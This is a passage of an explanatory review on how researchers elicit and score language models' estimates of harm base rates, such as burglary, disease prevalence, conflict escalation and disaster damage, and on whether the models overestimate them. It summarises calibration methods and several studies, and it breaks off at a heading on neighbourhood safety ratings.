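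Where a developer doesn't reveal token probabilities, researchers can ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. This takes a lot of answers when the event is rare. If a model says "yes" with a probability of exactly 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 answers won't include a single "yes". Researchers can also vary the person the model answers for. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes giving a model the profiles of real survey respondents, having it answer for each of them, and counting the answers. *The Personality Trap* (2026) found that when models invented the people themselves, most were young and came from rich, educated Western backgrounds. Their risk of burglary may not be typical, so it matters that the respondents are real.

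The simplest method is to ask the model for the rate directly, such as the percentage of homes that have a burglary in a year. This works with any model and can produce rates far too small for sampling to detect. For rare events, asking for a number per 100,000 or per million is better, because a model that answers in whole percentages can't give a rate between 0 and 1%.

A researcher can instead offer ranges, such as below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, and 1% to 10%. The answers are easy to compare, but they don't show errors that fall within a single range. The options may also influence the answer, as Gerbner's two options, one in a hundred and one in ten, may have done.

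Finally, a researcher can ask for a full distribution, such as the shares of all causes of death, which must add up to 100%, or the probability the model assigns to each possible value of the burglary rate. Token probabilities can supply the second kind. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) explains how to do this when a model writes numbers one digit at a time. The probability of "23" is the probability of "2" multiplied by the probability that "3" follows it, and "2" counts as an answer only if the model then stops. The study's software showed only the five most likely tokens at each step, so the researchers excluded any case in which the probabilities of the visible answers added up to less than 90%.

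### The probability of a sentence, an answer and an event

Wagner and Abend use a biased coin to show that these methods don't all measure the same thing. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues a story about the coin will write "heads" as often as writers do in such stories, which may be more or less than 60%. A model that guesses the next toss should always guess heads, because that gives it the best chance of being right. Only a model that reports the coin's bias should give 60%.

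The same applies to burglary. A burglary may be a likely continuation of "When they got home, they found that". But if a researcher asks whether a particular household had a burglary, the best guess is "no" for every household. A model with a perfectly accurate estimate of the burglary rate could therefore answer "no" every time, and a researcher who counted the answers would conclude that the model's estimate was zero.

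Wagner and Abend argue that the token probabilities would equal the true rate only if the model had an accurate belief and answered at random in proportion to it. An assistant that did this would tell one household in a hundred that it had had a burglary, which would be odd behaviour. Having the model simulate survey respondents doesn't solve the problem if the question is about the burglary rate, because accurate simulations would repeat the public's mistakes. Asking the model for a percentage avoids these problems, because the most accurate answer it can give is its own estimate.

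That argument is about what the numbers mean, so stated percentages can still be inaccurate. Wagner and Abend accept that they often are, but think better training can fix this.

### Token probabilities against stated percentages

*Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) compared the two methods on facts about animals. Four models answered yes-or-no questions about 15 attributes of 101 animals, and Sengupta averaged their token probabilities. The models also stated percentages. Token probabilities were right 88.7% of the time and stated percentages 87.9%, but stated percentages did much worse on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. A model that gives a true statement a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 1% has a loss of 4.6. The average loss was 0.30 for token probabilities and 0.51 for stated percentages, not much better than the 0.57 from ignoring which animal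 the question was about.

The main reason is that the models stated exactly 0% or 100% in 89% to 99% of cases. Token probabilities were instead too low for "yes". When the averaged probability of "yes" was about 25%, the correct answer was yes 39% of the time, and when it was about 45%, the correct answer was yes 78% of the time. If the same bias affected questions about burglary, a model would seem to underestimate how common burglary is. Researchers can check for this by also asking whether the household went the year without a burglary.

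Sengupta's result doesn't refute Wagner and Abend. Whether an otter lays eggs has a definite answer, so a percentage given in reply expresses the model's confidence, whereas a burglary rate is itself a percentage. A second test came closer to base rates because it used questions about how common certain features were within groups, such as a class of animals or a type of tumour. The averaged token probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points for animals and tumours and 24 for irises. An estimate that is off by 10 points is tolerable if half the group has the feature, but useless for a burglary rate of 1%.

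*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites work by Meister and colleagues in which the percentages models stated were closer to the real distribution of public opinion than their token probabilities were. It also describes a test by Zhang and colleagues that compared stated probabilities with how often each answer appeared in a corpus. That comparison would be misleading for burglary, because a model that matched the corpus might still overestimate how common burglary is.

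### Asking for several estimates

People's guesses sometimes improve when they make several and average them, so researchers have tried the same with models. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models to give either one probability or five, and to weight each of the five by how likely it was. One question described a keen hiker and birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to both drive a lorry for a living and belong to a birdwatching club. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

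The five-estimate format didn't reliably remove bias. Jhang planned 45 tests on six model set-ups, covering well-known errors such as neglecting base rates and being swayed by an irrelevant number. Only 11 tests showed an effect in the predicted direction, and only one of those effects reached the minimum size Jhang had decided in advance would matter. In that case, the format made the error worse.

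A later experiment suggests why the method can make estimates less accurate. It used problems whose correct answer follows from the figures in the question. For example, if 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people, someone who tests positive has an 8.3% chance of having the disease. Models that were asked to weight their estimates were off by 2.75 percentage points more, on average, than models that gave several estimates without weights. But weighted and unweighted averages of the same estimates differed in error by less than 0.1 points. Asking for weights therefore seems to change the estimates themselves.

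In another of Jhang's experiments, a smaller answer scale made models much less likely to repeat a percentage from the question, but it also made their answers less accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about offering ranges. For base rates, it seems safer to ask a plain question in several wordings, each in a separate conversation, than to ask for five numbers at once, because those numbers depend on one another.

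### Scoring the answers

The choice of score can determine whether an overestimate of harm shows up. In the table, three invented models estimate how common three harms are, which actually affect 10%, 1% and 0.1% of people. The last column shows the typical factor by which each model is wrong, calculated as a geometric mean.

| Model | Estimates (%) | Average absolute error (points) | Typical factor |
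|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 2, 0.2 | 3.7 | 2.0 times too high |
| B | 5, 0.5, 0.05 | 1.9 | 2.0 times too low |
| C | 10, 1, 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.1 times too high |

Absolute error is the distance between the estimate and the true value, so it doesn't show whether a model overestimates or underestimates. It also depends almost entirely on the most common harm. Model C has the lowest absolute error, although its estimate for the rarest harm is nine times too high.

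Signed error on a logarithmic scale solves both problems. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the estimate to the true figure, so it is positive for overestimates and negative for underestimates, and an estimate of twice the true figure gives the same error whether the harm is rare or common. It can't be calculated when a model answers 0%, which models often do, because zero has no logarithm. Jhang dealt with a similar problem by treating any answer below 0.5% as 0.5%, which is reasonable for probabilities of 1% or more. But the risk of dying in a terrorist attack in 2023 was about one in 21 million, so the same rule would turn an answer of 0% into an overestimate by a factor of about 100,000.

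Rank agreement can show that a model ranks some events too high relative to others, and Pachur used it to test people for a bias towards dramatic causes of death. It can't detect a general overestimate, because all three models put the harms in the right order.

Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping a model's predictions by probability and checking how often each group is right. If the model is well calibrated, about 30% of the predictions it gives a 30% probability turn out to be true. A chart of these groups shows whether the estimates are too high or too low, but the usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their direction. In Sengupta's animal test, this error was almost the same for stated percentages (0.089) and token probabilities (0.095), despite the large difference in log loss. For a base rate, researchers can skip the grouping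 and compare the model's estimate directly with the official figure.

### How small numbers grow

Even a large positive error doesn't show that a model exaggerates harm. Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, explain why with a model of how people estimate shares of a population. It uses odds, which compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. In their account, people start from the logarithm of the odds suggested by what they know and move part of the way towards a typical value. If $p$ is the true share, $c$ the typical one and $m$ the estimate, then

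$$\log\frac{m}{1-m} = \gamma \log\frac{p}{1-p} + (1-\gamma)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The weight $\gamma$ shows how much people rely on what they know about this particular group. When $c$ is 50%, the last term is zero, so the estimated log-odds are $\gamma$ times the true ones. For example, an event with a probability of 1% has log-odds of −4.60. If $\gamma$ is 0.6, the estimated log-odds are −2.76, which converts back to a probability of about 6%. The next table shows the results for other values.

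| True share (%) | Estimate (%) | Estimate divided by truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 79 | 0.9 |

The formula doesn't depend on whether the event is harmful. A model could estimate a murder rate of 0.001% as 0.1% and make the same error for an equally rare harmless event. Moving an estimate towards a typical value can be sensible when there is only weak evidence that a share is tiny, because that evidence may be unrepresentative.

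Landy and colleagues tested the formula on a survey in which people in 14 countries estimated the size of groups such as immigrants, Muslims and the unemployed. It reduced the typical error from 17 percentage points to 6. People in every country overestimated the number of immigrants, in some cases by a factor of eight. But in most countries the estimates were lower than the formula predicted for a group of that size, so a researcher who looked only at the raw error would have been wrong about the direction of any bias about immigrants.

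A language model's $\gamma$ may not be 0.6, or even below 1. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared models' token probabilities with how often people completed a sentence with the same word, and found a slope of about 0.24. In *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026), the slope was about 1.16 when models revised probabilities in response to evidence, so they moved slightly too far towards the extremes. Neither study concerns base rates, so the slope for those has to come from the model's own estimates of how common many harmless events are.

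### A matched pair

Suppose 1% of households have a burglary each year and 1% win a raffle prize. A model estimates 9% for burglary and 6% for raffle prizes. Its odds for burglary are 0.099, compared with true odds of 0.0101, so they are 9.8 times too high. Its odds for the raffle are 6.3 times too high. Dividing 9.8 by 6.3 gives a harm-specific overestimate of about 1.55. Most of the burglary overestimate therefore comes from a general tendency to overestimate small shares. If the model had estimated 12% for raffle prizes, it would have underestimated burglary relative to an equally common harmless event, even though 9% is far too high.

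A small mismatch in how common the two events really are can produce a false result. Suppose the raffle winners really make up 2% of households and the model estimates 11%. The same division now gives 1.62. But with a $\gamma$ of 0.6, the rarer event would look more overestimated by a factor of 1.32 even if harm had no effect, so only the remaining factor of 1.22 could be due to harm.

An American survey includes a pair like this for people's estimates, though neither group is harmful. Scientific American's *People Think Minority Groups Are Bigger Than They Really Are* reports that respondents thought 30% of Americans lived in New York City, when the true figure was 3%. YouGov, which ran the survey, found the same estimate and the same true share for gay men and lesbians. The New York result makes it more likely that people overestimate small groups in general, and less likely that the estimate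 for gay men and lesbians is only the result of prejudice or television. But New York is on television a lot too, so television could have raised both estimates.

A matched test can also find a real difference between groups. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) dispute that people overestimate minorities only because their estimates move towards a typical value. They describe experiments in which people saw a series of faces and then estimated what share belonged to a minority. When the share was 25%, people overestimated it more if the minority was Black than if it was White. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50%, which can't happen if estimates only move towards a typical value of 50% or less. Kardosh and Sklar attribute the overestimation to attention, since minority faces stand out and are easier to remember.

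When testing language models, researchers should match harmful and harmless events on more than frequency. Governments publish burglary rates, but probably nobody publishes a national rate for winning raffle prizes. A model that knows less about raffles may move its estimate further towards 50%, which would hide a real bias about burglary. The harmless event should therefore have a published rate too, and be about as newsworthy as the harmful one. Researchers also need many pairs, because the model may have memorised one of the figures.

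### Choosing the true figure

Whether a model's estimate is too high or too low can depend on which official figure it is compared with. Gerbner's footnote gives violent crime rates of 0.41 per 100 people from police data and 3.3 per 100 from a victim survey. A model that answered 2% would be at almost five times the police figure but about 40% below the survey figure. For violence and theft, a victim survey is usually closer to what people mean by the question, but it leaves out murder, because the victims can't be interviewed, and some people won't tell an interviewer about abuse at home. If the estimate is too high by one source and too low by the other, the direction of the error is unknown.

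The question also has to specify what to count. The number of crimes per 100 people is higher than the percentage of people who are victims, because some people are victims more than once. The question has to specify the period too. A yearly risk of 1% adds up to a 39% chance over 50 years if each year is independent of the others, so a model that answers a vague question with a lifetime figure will seem to greatly overestimate the risk. For rare disasters, the choice of year can matter most. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States in 2023 but almost 3,000 in 2001. A question that names no country is also hard to mark, because the model may answer for the United States or for the whole world.

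### What "rare" means

Models often describe risks in words, which researchers might want to convert into numbers. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, tested how four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) interpreted such words in patients' questions. They compared the results with an earlier analysis of how people understand the words and with the European Commission's guidelines for describing side effects.

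| Word | European Commission (%) | People, average (%) | Chatbots, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Uncommon | 0.1 to 1 | 17.6 | 11.8 |
| Common | 1 to 10 | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Very common | 10 or more | 60.1 | 64.8 |

The chatbots' interpretations were closer to ordinary usage than to the guidelines, but they varied. Gemini's figure for "common" was 65.5%, while Claude's was 16.5%. Official definitions also differ. Under the American definition that Vanderbilt Health quotes, a rare disease affects fewer than about one person in 1,650.

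Jackson and colleagues got these numbers by instructing the chatbots to provide them. Without that instruction, ChatGPT and Gemini gave no number in about 93% of cases, and Claude gave none in 31%. Anxious wording and more serious illnesses made the chatbots less likely to give a number, so analysing only the answers with numbers would underrepresent the most frightening risks. When the chatbots had to give a number, anxious wording or a serious illness significantly changed it for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word.

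Jackson and colleagues tested chatbots in March 2025, but newer models also differ from people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic gave eleven probability words to 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, without any medical context. On average, the models put the words in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The models rated "possible" at about 51%, compared with 37% for people and 30% for the chatbots in Jackson's study. There was weak evidence that the models inflated "unlikely" and "improbable" by about two percentage points more than "likely" and "probable".

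A model could overestimate harm just by misreading frequency words. When a leaflet calls a side effect "rare", the word officially means at most 1 in 1,000. If a model read the leaflet and reported the risk as 4.2%, its estimate would be at least 42 times too high, and the error would be unrelated to how often the news reports side effects.

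## Model estimates checked against official statistics

Nobody seems to have repeated Lichtenstein and colleagues' test of 41 causes of death on language models, or published an equivalent test for crime victims, terrorism or accidents. Such tests would be easy to run because the questions are short and the true figures are public.

Some studies address related questions but do not test whether skewed training data makes models overestimate how common harm is. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for the availability heuristic by adding a recent example of an outcome to the prompt and checking whether the model's estimate of that outcome changes. This shows how a model reacts to a new example, not whether news stories in its training data influenced it. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were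 more concerned than people about risks to health and safety, but it did not measure how common models thought those harms were. Evidence on models' frequency estimates therefore has to come from studies designed for other purposes.

### Illness, drug use and other conditions

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison between models' estimates and official figures, using ten American datasets. Four are health surveys covering illness, drug use, medical care and insurance. The other six cover employment and income, household finances, political views, college degrees, occupations and arrests.

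From these they built 75 simple tasks and 94 multi-condition ones. The simple tasks cover how one thing varies with another, such as diabetes by state or heroin use by age. The multi-condition tasks cover a yes-or-no outcome for people with two to five stated characteristics, such as depression by age, sex, race and income.

Plečko and colleagues obtained estimates in two ways. First, they asked about an individual, for example whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and read the token probabilities of the lettered answers. If "yes" had a probability of 1% and "no" had 3%, they recorded an estimate of 25%. They averaged the results over different answer orders because models may favour a particular letter. Second, they asked for the probability directly and offered 22 options: 0%, 100%, and twenty ranges of five percentage points each. They took the midpoint of whichever range the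 model chose.

Each task's score was based on the average distance between the model's estimates and the survey figures, with larger groups given more weight. A model scored 100 if its estimates were as close to the survey figures as sampling error allows. It scored zero if it did no better than a guess that requires almost no knowledge, such as giving every answer the same probability. For yes-or-no outcomes, a second guess treated the more common answer as certain for everyone, and whichever guess was closer to the survey figures set the zero point.

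The best models averaged 22 out of 100 on the simple tasks and 17 on the multi-condition ones using token probabilities, and 41 and 33 with direct questions. This supports Wagner and Abend's view that a model should state a probability, although even the higher scores are low.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini outperformed the openly available models on 63 of the multi-condition tasks. But a baseline that gave everyone the overall rate, such as the national diabetes rate regardless of age or income, had an average score of 46 on those tasks. Plečko and colleagues point out that every model would have scored close to zero if this baseline had set the zero point.

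A model can fall short of that baseline even if it gets the overall rate right. Suppose 8% of one group and 12% of an equally large group have a disease, and a model estimates 2% and 18%. Its average of 10% is correct, but each estimate is off by 6 points. Answering 10% for both groups would be off by only 2 points each. The low scores could therefore come from wrong overall rates, from exaggerated differences between groups, or from both. Only wrong overall rates would be relevant to whether models overestimate harm.

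The FBI tasks are the only ones about crime. They cover the sex and race of people arrested for each type of crime, so they don't test how common crime is either. A model could give the exact share of people arrested for burglary who are men and still badly misestimate how many homes are burgled each year.

### What a score of zero can show

The scores don't show whether estimates were too high or too low. If 10% of a group has a disease, an error of 10 points scores zero, because guessing that nobody has it would be that far off. Answers of 5% and 15% are both off by 5 points, so both score 50. Plečko and colleagues don't report signed errors, but they have released the code and data needed to calculate them.

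The scores of zero are more informative, because an estimate can't go below 0%. In this example, a model can only be off by 10 points or more if it answers 0% or at least 20%. The same logic applies to any outcome that affects well under a quarter of people. Unless the model answered 0% throughout, a score of zero means it gave at least double the true rate for some groups.

This lets us infer the direction of some errors. When asked directly, two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, scored exactly zero on all 33 multi-condition tasks about drug use and smoking. Eleven of these tasks were about whether people had ever used cocaine, which is true of well under a quarter of Americans. So unless these models answered 0% for everyone, they estimated at least twice the actual rate of cocaine use for some groups.

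GPT-4.1 scored zero on eleven tasks. Two were about health insurance, which most Americans have. The same reasoning implies that GPT-4.1 at least doubled the share of people without insurance in some groups, unless it estimated that everyone was insured. The reasoning also applies to the one task about smoking in the past month, because that is uncommon too. The other eight were about marijuana, which roughly half of the people in many groups have tried. A guess of 50% is already accurate for those groups, so a model can score zero by being slightly off in either direction.

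A general tendency to overestimate small shares could explain these results just as well as a bias towards harm could. Cocaine use, smoking and lack of insurance are all undesirable, but each also affects a minority of people, and Plečko and colleagues didn't match them with equally uncommon harmless outcomes.

The answer options could also create an overestimate by themselves. If a condition affects 0.1% of people, the correct range is 0% to 5%, and its midpoint is 2.5%. A model that chose the right range would therefore appear to overestimate its prevalence by a factor of 25.

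### Published figures and figures nobody has published

Crime stories are more likely to distort a rate that a model has to estimate than one it has memorized from a published source, so tests need to separate the two kinds of rate.

Plečko and colleagues found that models did best on arrests, census data, college degrees and occupations. Government websites publish the detailed figures for three of these four, so the exact tables may have been in the models' training data, and this pattern suggests recall. The researchers tested for memorisation by checking whether models scored higher on questions they answered more confidently, and found no such relationship. However, that check is better at detecting memorised questions and answers than general familiarity with the tables.

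GPT-4.1 scored zero on eleven tasks, and it scored zero on all of them again when it was allowed to search the web. The questions were about narrow groups, such as women of a certain age and level of education, and a search may well not find figures for exactly those groups.

They also tested whether models could learn rates from stories. They took 2,500 people from the drug survey and 2,500 from a health survey, and had another model write a short life story about each one. Drug use and illness appeared in the stories in about the same proportions as in the population. Training Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on these stories didn't consistently improve their scores, and some fell. But a few thousand stories are very little text compared with pretraining data, so the result is weak evidence about how millions of news articles might affect a model.

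Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) designed the questions in *OPENESTIMATE* so that models would be unlikely to recall the answers. They calculated 178 quantities from three American datasets: job listings from Glassdoor, company finances from PitchBook, and a national health survey. Nineteen described a whole dataset, such as the average weight of American adults. The other 159 described subgroups that a program defined by up to three randomly chosen criteria, such as adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Few of these subgroup figures are likely to have been published.

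Renda and colleagues asked each model for a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing any data. The model chose its shape and parameters, so the answer included a best estimate and a degree of uncertainty. The researchers then compared the best estimate with one based on a few real cases, such as five randomly selected patients. The table shows how often o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth.

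| Number of real cases | Jobs (%) | Company finances (%) | Health (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 51 | 74 |
| 10 | 22 | 51 | 60 |
| 20 | 13 | 49 | 47 |
| 30 | 9 | 51 | 38 |

By this measure, o4-mini's health estimates were about as accurate as estimates from a sample of 10 to 20 patients, while its job estimates were less accurate than those from a sample of five listings. Judged by the average size of their errors, most models did no better than a sample of five cases in any of the three areas, and some did much worse. Models sometimes missed by a lot, which affects an average more than a count of wins.

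The health results may look better than they should for rare conditions. The comparison estimate was based on the assumption, before seeing any patients, that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, so finding no cases among five patients gives an estimate of one in seven, or 14%. If a disease affects 1% of people, five patients will include no cases 95% of the time. A model could then answer 10%, ten times the true rate, and still be closer to it than the comparison estimate.

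Like Plečko and colleagues, Renda and colleagues measured the size of errors but not their direction, and their datasets contain no crimes or accidents. But their method would work well for testing whether models overestimate harm. A researcher could pick random subgroups from a crime victimisation survey and ask models what share of each was robbed or assaulted. A model that has memorised the national rate would still have to estimate the rate for, say, divorced people over 50 who rent their homes.

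### Text, model and disease rates compared

To find out whether training text causes an error, researchers need to know what the text contains, what the model estimates and what is true. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) compared all three for diseases in *Cross-Care*. They used the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text that anyone could inspect, and two families of models trained only on it, Pythia and Mamba.

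For each of 89 diseases, a program counted how often the disease's name appeared in the text near words for men, women or non-binary people, and near words for six racial or ethnic groups. The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "diabetes patients are usually women in America", using ten different wordings. For each disease, they ranked the groups by the counts and again by the model's probabilities. For 15 of the diseases, they also ranked the groups by official figures.

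Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 (exact opposites) to 1 (complete agreement). For Pythia and Mamba, tau between the models' rankings and the official ones was close to zero at every model size. The models' rankings usually agreed more closely with how often the Pile mentioned each group with a disease, especially on gender. That agreement was still limited, because the racial group a model ranked first for a disease was often not the one the Pile mentioned most with it. On gender, larger models' rankings generally matched the Pile less closely than smaller models' rankings did.

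The researchers also tested widely used models trained on other data, including Llama 3 and Mistral, in four languages. Tau between the models' rankings and the official ones ranged from −0.73 to 0.33 and averaged −0.06. Post-training didn't bring any of the models closer to the official figures. Most post-training methods barely changed how Llama 2 ranked racial groups, so the researchers suggested that pretraining data matters more.

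Cross-Care's comparison has a flaw that weakens these results as evidence that models absorb the proportions of their text and not those of the world. The official figures were rates within each group, whereas the sentences were about who the patients usually are. Suppose a group that makes up 60% of the population has a disease rate of 10%, and a group that makes up 1% has a rate of 15%. Among 100,000 people, the first group has 6,000 patients and the second has 150, so patients usually belong to the first group even though the second has the higher rate. A model that preferred the sentence about the first group would be right, but Cross-Care would count its ranking as wrong.

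This probably affected the results for race. White people were the group mentioned most often with 87 of the 89 diseases in the Pile, while official rates were often highest among Indigenous people. Both findings can be accurate because White Americans far outnumber Indigenous Americans. The program also couldn't distinguish references to white people from references to white blood cells.

Cross-Care compared groups within each disease. It didn't test whether models rate a much-discussed disease as more common than a neglected one, which is the question that matters for overestimating harm. The researchers note that they could have asked models for prevalence rates directly but chose to study broader associations instead.

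Later studies have the same gap. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compared associations between diseases and demographic groups in online text with GPT-4's output and actual US rates, so it also concerns who has a disease rather than how common the disease is. *How does my language model understand clinical text?* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) compared pretraining text, model performance and the language of real clinical notes. Models interpreted medical jargon better if it was common in pretraining corpora, but jargon that doctors use frequently was often rare in those corpora. This shows that text frequency affects how well models interpret jargon, but not that it affects their estimates of how common anything is.

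### Forecasts of war

One study of war, Nemkova's *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), combines media coverage, model output and a record of what happened. Nemkova counted English-language news articles per conflict event in 22 countries from 2020 to early 2026, using event counts from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event, Ukraine had 4.2 and Israel had 63.9.

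Nemkova gave Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o the name of a country and a 30-day period, and asked them to predict whether deaths from armed conflict would exceed the recent level by more than 30%. The table shows how often each model predicted such an increase in the 660 test cases. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy figures Nemkova reports.

| Articles per conflict event | Cases | Actual escalations | Predicted by Llama | Predicted by GPT-4o |
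|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 210 | 53 | 210 | 145 |
| 2 to 10 | 330 | 74 | 211 | 128 |
| More than 10 | 120 | 5 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 660 | 132 | 456 | 273 |

Llama predicted about 3.5 times as many escalations as actually occurred, and GPT-4o predicted about twice as many. This is the clearest overestimate of harm among the results that compare models with real outcomes.

However, the models did not simply predict more violence where each event got more articles. The last group had the most articles per event, but the models predicted the fewest escalations there, and GPT-4o missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The group also includes Poland and Belarus, which had almost no armed conflict to report and got their coverage for other reasons, so articles per event is a poor measure of how strongly a model associates a country with war.

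Nemkova interprets the results as showing that the models sort countries into types instead of forecasting. Llama seems to have treated Somalia or Myanmar as a place where things get worse, whatever the month. In support of this, a simple statistical formula that used recent violence figures but not the country's identity outscored both models, with 0.40 against 0.37 for Llama and 0.33 for GPT-4o. The formula had information that the models lacked, but when Nemkova added recent event counts to the prompts, the models' overall scores fell to 0.25 and 0.17.

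The models made yes-or-no predictions, so the excess doesn't mean they estimated that 69% or 41% of periods bring an escalation. A model may also predict an escalation because it treats a missed war as worse than a false alarm. To test whether the error is specific to harm, researchers could ask the same models whether deaths would fall by an equally unusual amount. A model that answered "yes" just as often would have a general tendency to predict change. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

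### Disaster damage

More recent models also make errors that depend on a place's history. In *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models that can interpret images, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, on pairs of satellite images from 43 disasters. One image in each pair showed an area before the disaster, with every building intact, and the other showed it afterwards, with damaged buildings. The researchers asked the models whether each image showed damage, and varied only whether the prompt named a place and which one. The table gives the average results.

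| Place named in the prompt | Intact images called damaged (%) | Damaged images called damaged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 68.5 |
| The place shown | 12.6 | 72.7 |
| A place not known for disasters | 2.5 | 54.5 |

Naming the site of a disaster made models report damage more often, whether or not there was any, while naming an ordinary place made them report it less often. The models therefore overreported damage in some cases and underreported it in others, depending on what they associated with the name.

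The models underestimated damage overall, even when the prompt named a place associated with a disaster. Half of the images showed damage, but the models reported it in about 38% of them when the prompt named no place, 43% when it gave the true place name, and 29% when it gave an ordinary one. The models could still make harmful mistakes because the error varied between places. In a simulated emergency with one rescue team and two sites, one damaged and one intact, models sent the team to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when that site had the name of a disaster area and the damaged site had an ordinary name than when the names were swapped.

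For open models, Chen, Dai and colleagues measured how much each model knew about each disaster by asking it questions without images. The more the models knew about a disaster, the more its place name and date raised false alarms, with a correlation of 0.55. The number of web mentions was a weaker predictor, at 0.24, about the same as the death toll. This is some evidence against the idea that models simply respond to the amount of text about an event, but the models learned what they know about these disasters from text, and web mentions are only a rough guide to what was in their training data.

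False alarms rose to 21.6% when the prompt included both the place and the date of the disaster. When the researchers changed the date to one before the disaster, the commercial models no longer raised extra false alarms. Those models were evidently using knowledge of the particular event, not a general association between the place and danger.

### Good and bad outcomes

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested 16 models for a general bias towards good or bad outcomes, using 60 invented scenarios about matters such as exams, business and health. Each model was asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure, which should add up to 100%. The score is the stated probability of success minus the probability of success implied by the failure answer (100% minus the probability of failure). Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism and a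 negative one as pessimism. Fourteen models had positive scores, and two of Anthropic's larger models had negative ones.

But this score can't show optimism, because it is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, which stays the same if they swap places. A model scores +10 whether it gives success 70% and failure 40% or the reverse. A positive score shows that a model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question mentions.

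That finding still matters for estimates of harm, because a model that overestimates whatever a question mentions would overestimate how common burglary is when asked about it. It would do the same for raffle prizes.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven models before and after post-training. The score fell in all five models from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four of Meta's Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. Post-training can therefore change stated probabilities substantially, and in different directions for different developers' models. When a scenario included the true rate, all the models repeated it correctly. They were inconsistent only when they had to estimate a probability themselves, which is another reason to test recall and estimation separately.

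### Forecasting tournaments

Plečko's and Renda's benchmarks tested models from 2025 or earlier, and forecasting results suggest that models have improved a lot since. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters give probabilities for the same future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI models have likely matched superforecasters on another test, ForecastBench (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, 2026).

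A forecaster who greatly overestimated every danger would lose points whenever nothing bad happened. The models scored close to professionals, so a very large bias is unlikely, at least on the subjects of these tournaments. In spring, the subjects included health and pandemics, geopolitics and nuclear risks, but also company sales, sport and cryptocurrencies.

The comparison could easily miss a moderate bias. Metaculus scores are logarithmic, so if professionals correctly give an event a 1% chance and the AI systems forecast 5%, the systems score about 4 points lower than the professionals when the event doesn't happen and about 161 points higher when it does. On average, they score about 2.5 points lower per question. In spring, the margin of error on the average difference was about 3.6 points, so the comparison might not have revealed a fivefold overestimate even if the systems had made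 one on every question.

The tournaments also test more than what models learned in training. The best-performing systems usually search for current news. Metaculus prompts its own systems to consider what would happen if nothing changed, and to give that outcome extra weight because the world usually changes slowly. This instruction should lower estimates for wars, epidemics and other sudden events. A system could therefore forecast well even if its underlying model overestimated such dangers.

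Metaculus broke down the spring results by question format, but not by whether the event was harmful. The AI team did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and slightly better on numerical ones, though the samples were small. With little extra work, researchers could compare the average probability the systems gave to harmful events with the share of those events that happened, then do the same for harmless events. Running the models without news searches or special instructions would show whether any bias was already there after training.

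## Model ratings of how dangerous places and the world are

Someone looking for a flat is more likely to ask a chatbot whether an area is safe than to ask for its assault rate. The chatbot's answer is a rating, which no official statistic can show to be wrong, but researchers can check whether a model ranks places correctly and whether it gives different ratings to places with the same crime rate.

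### Safety ratings for neighbourhoods

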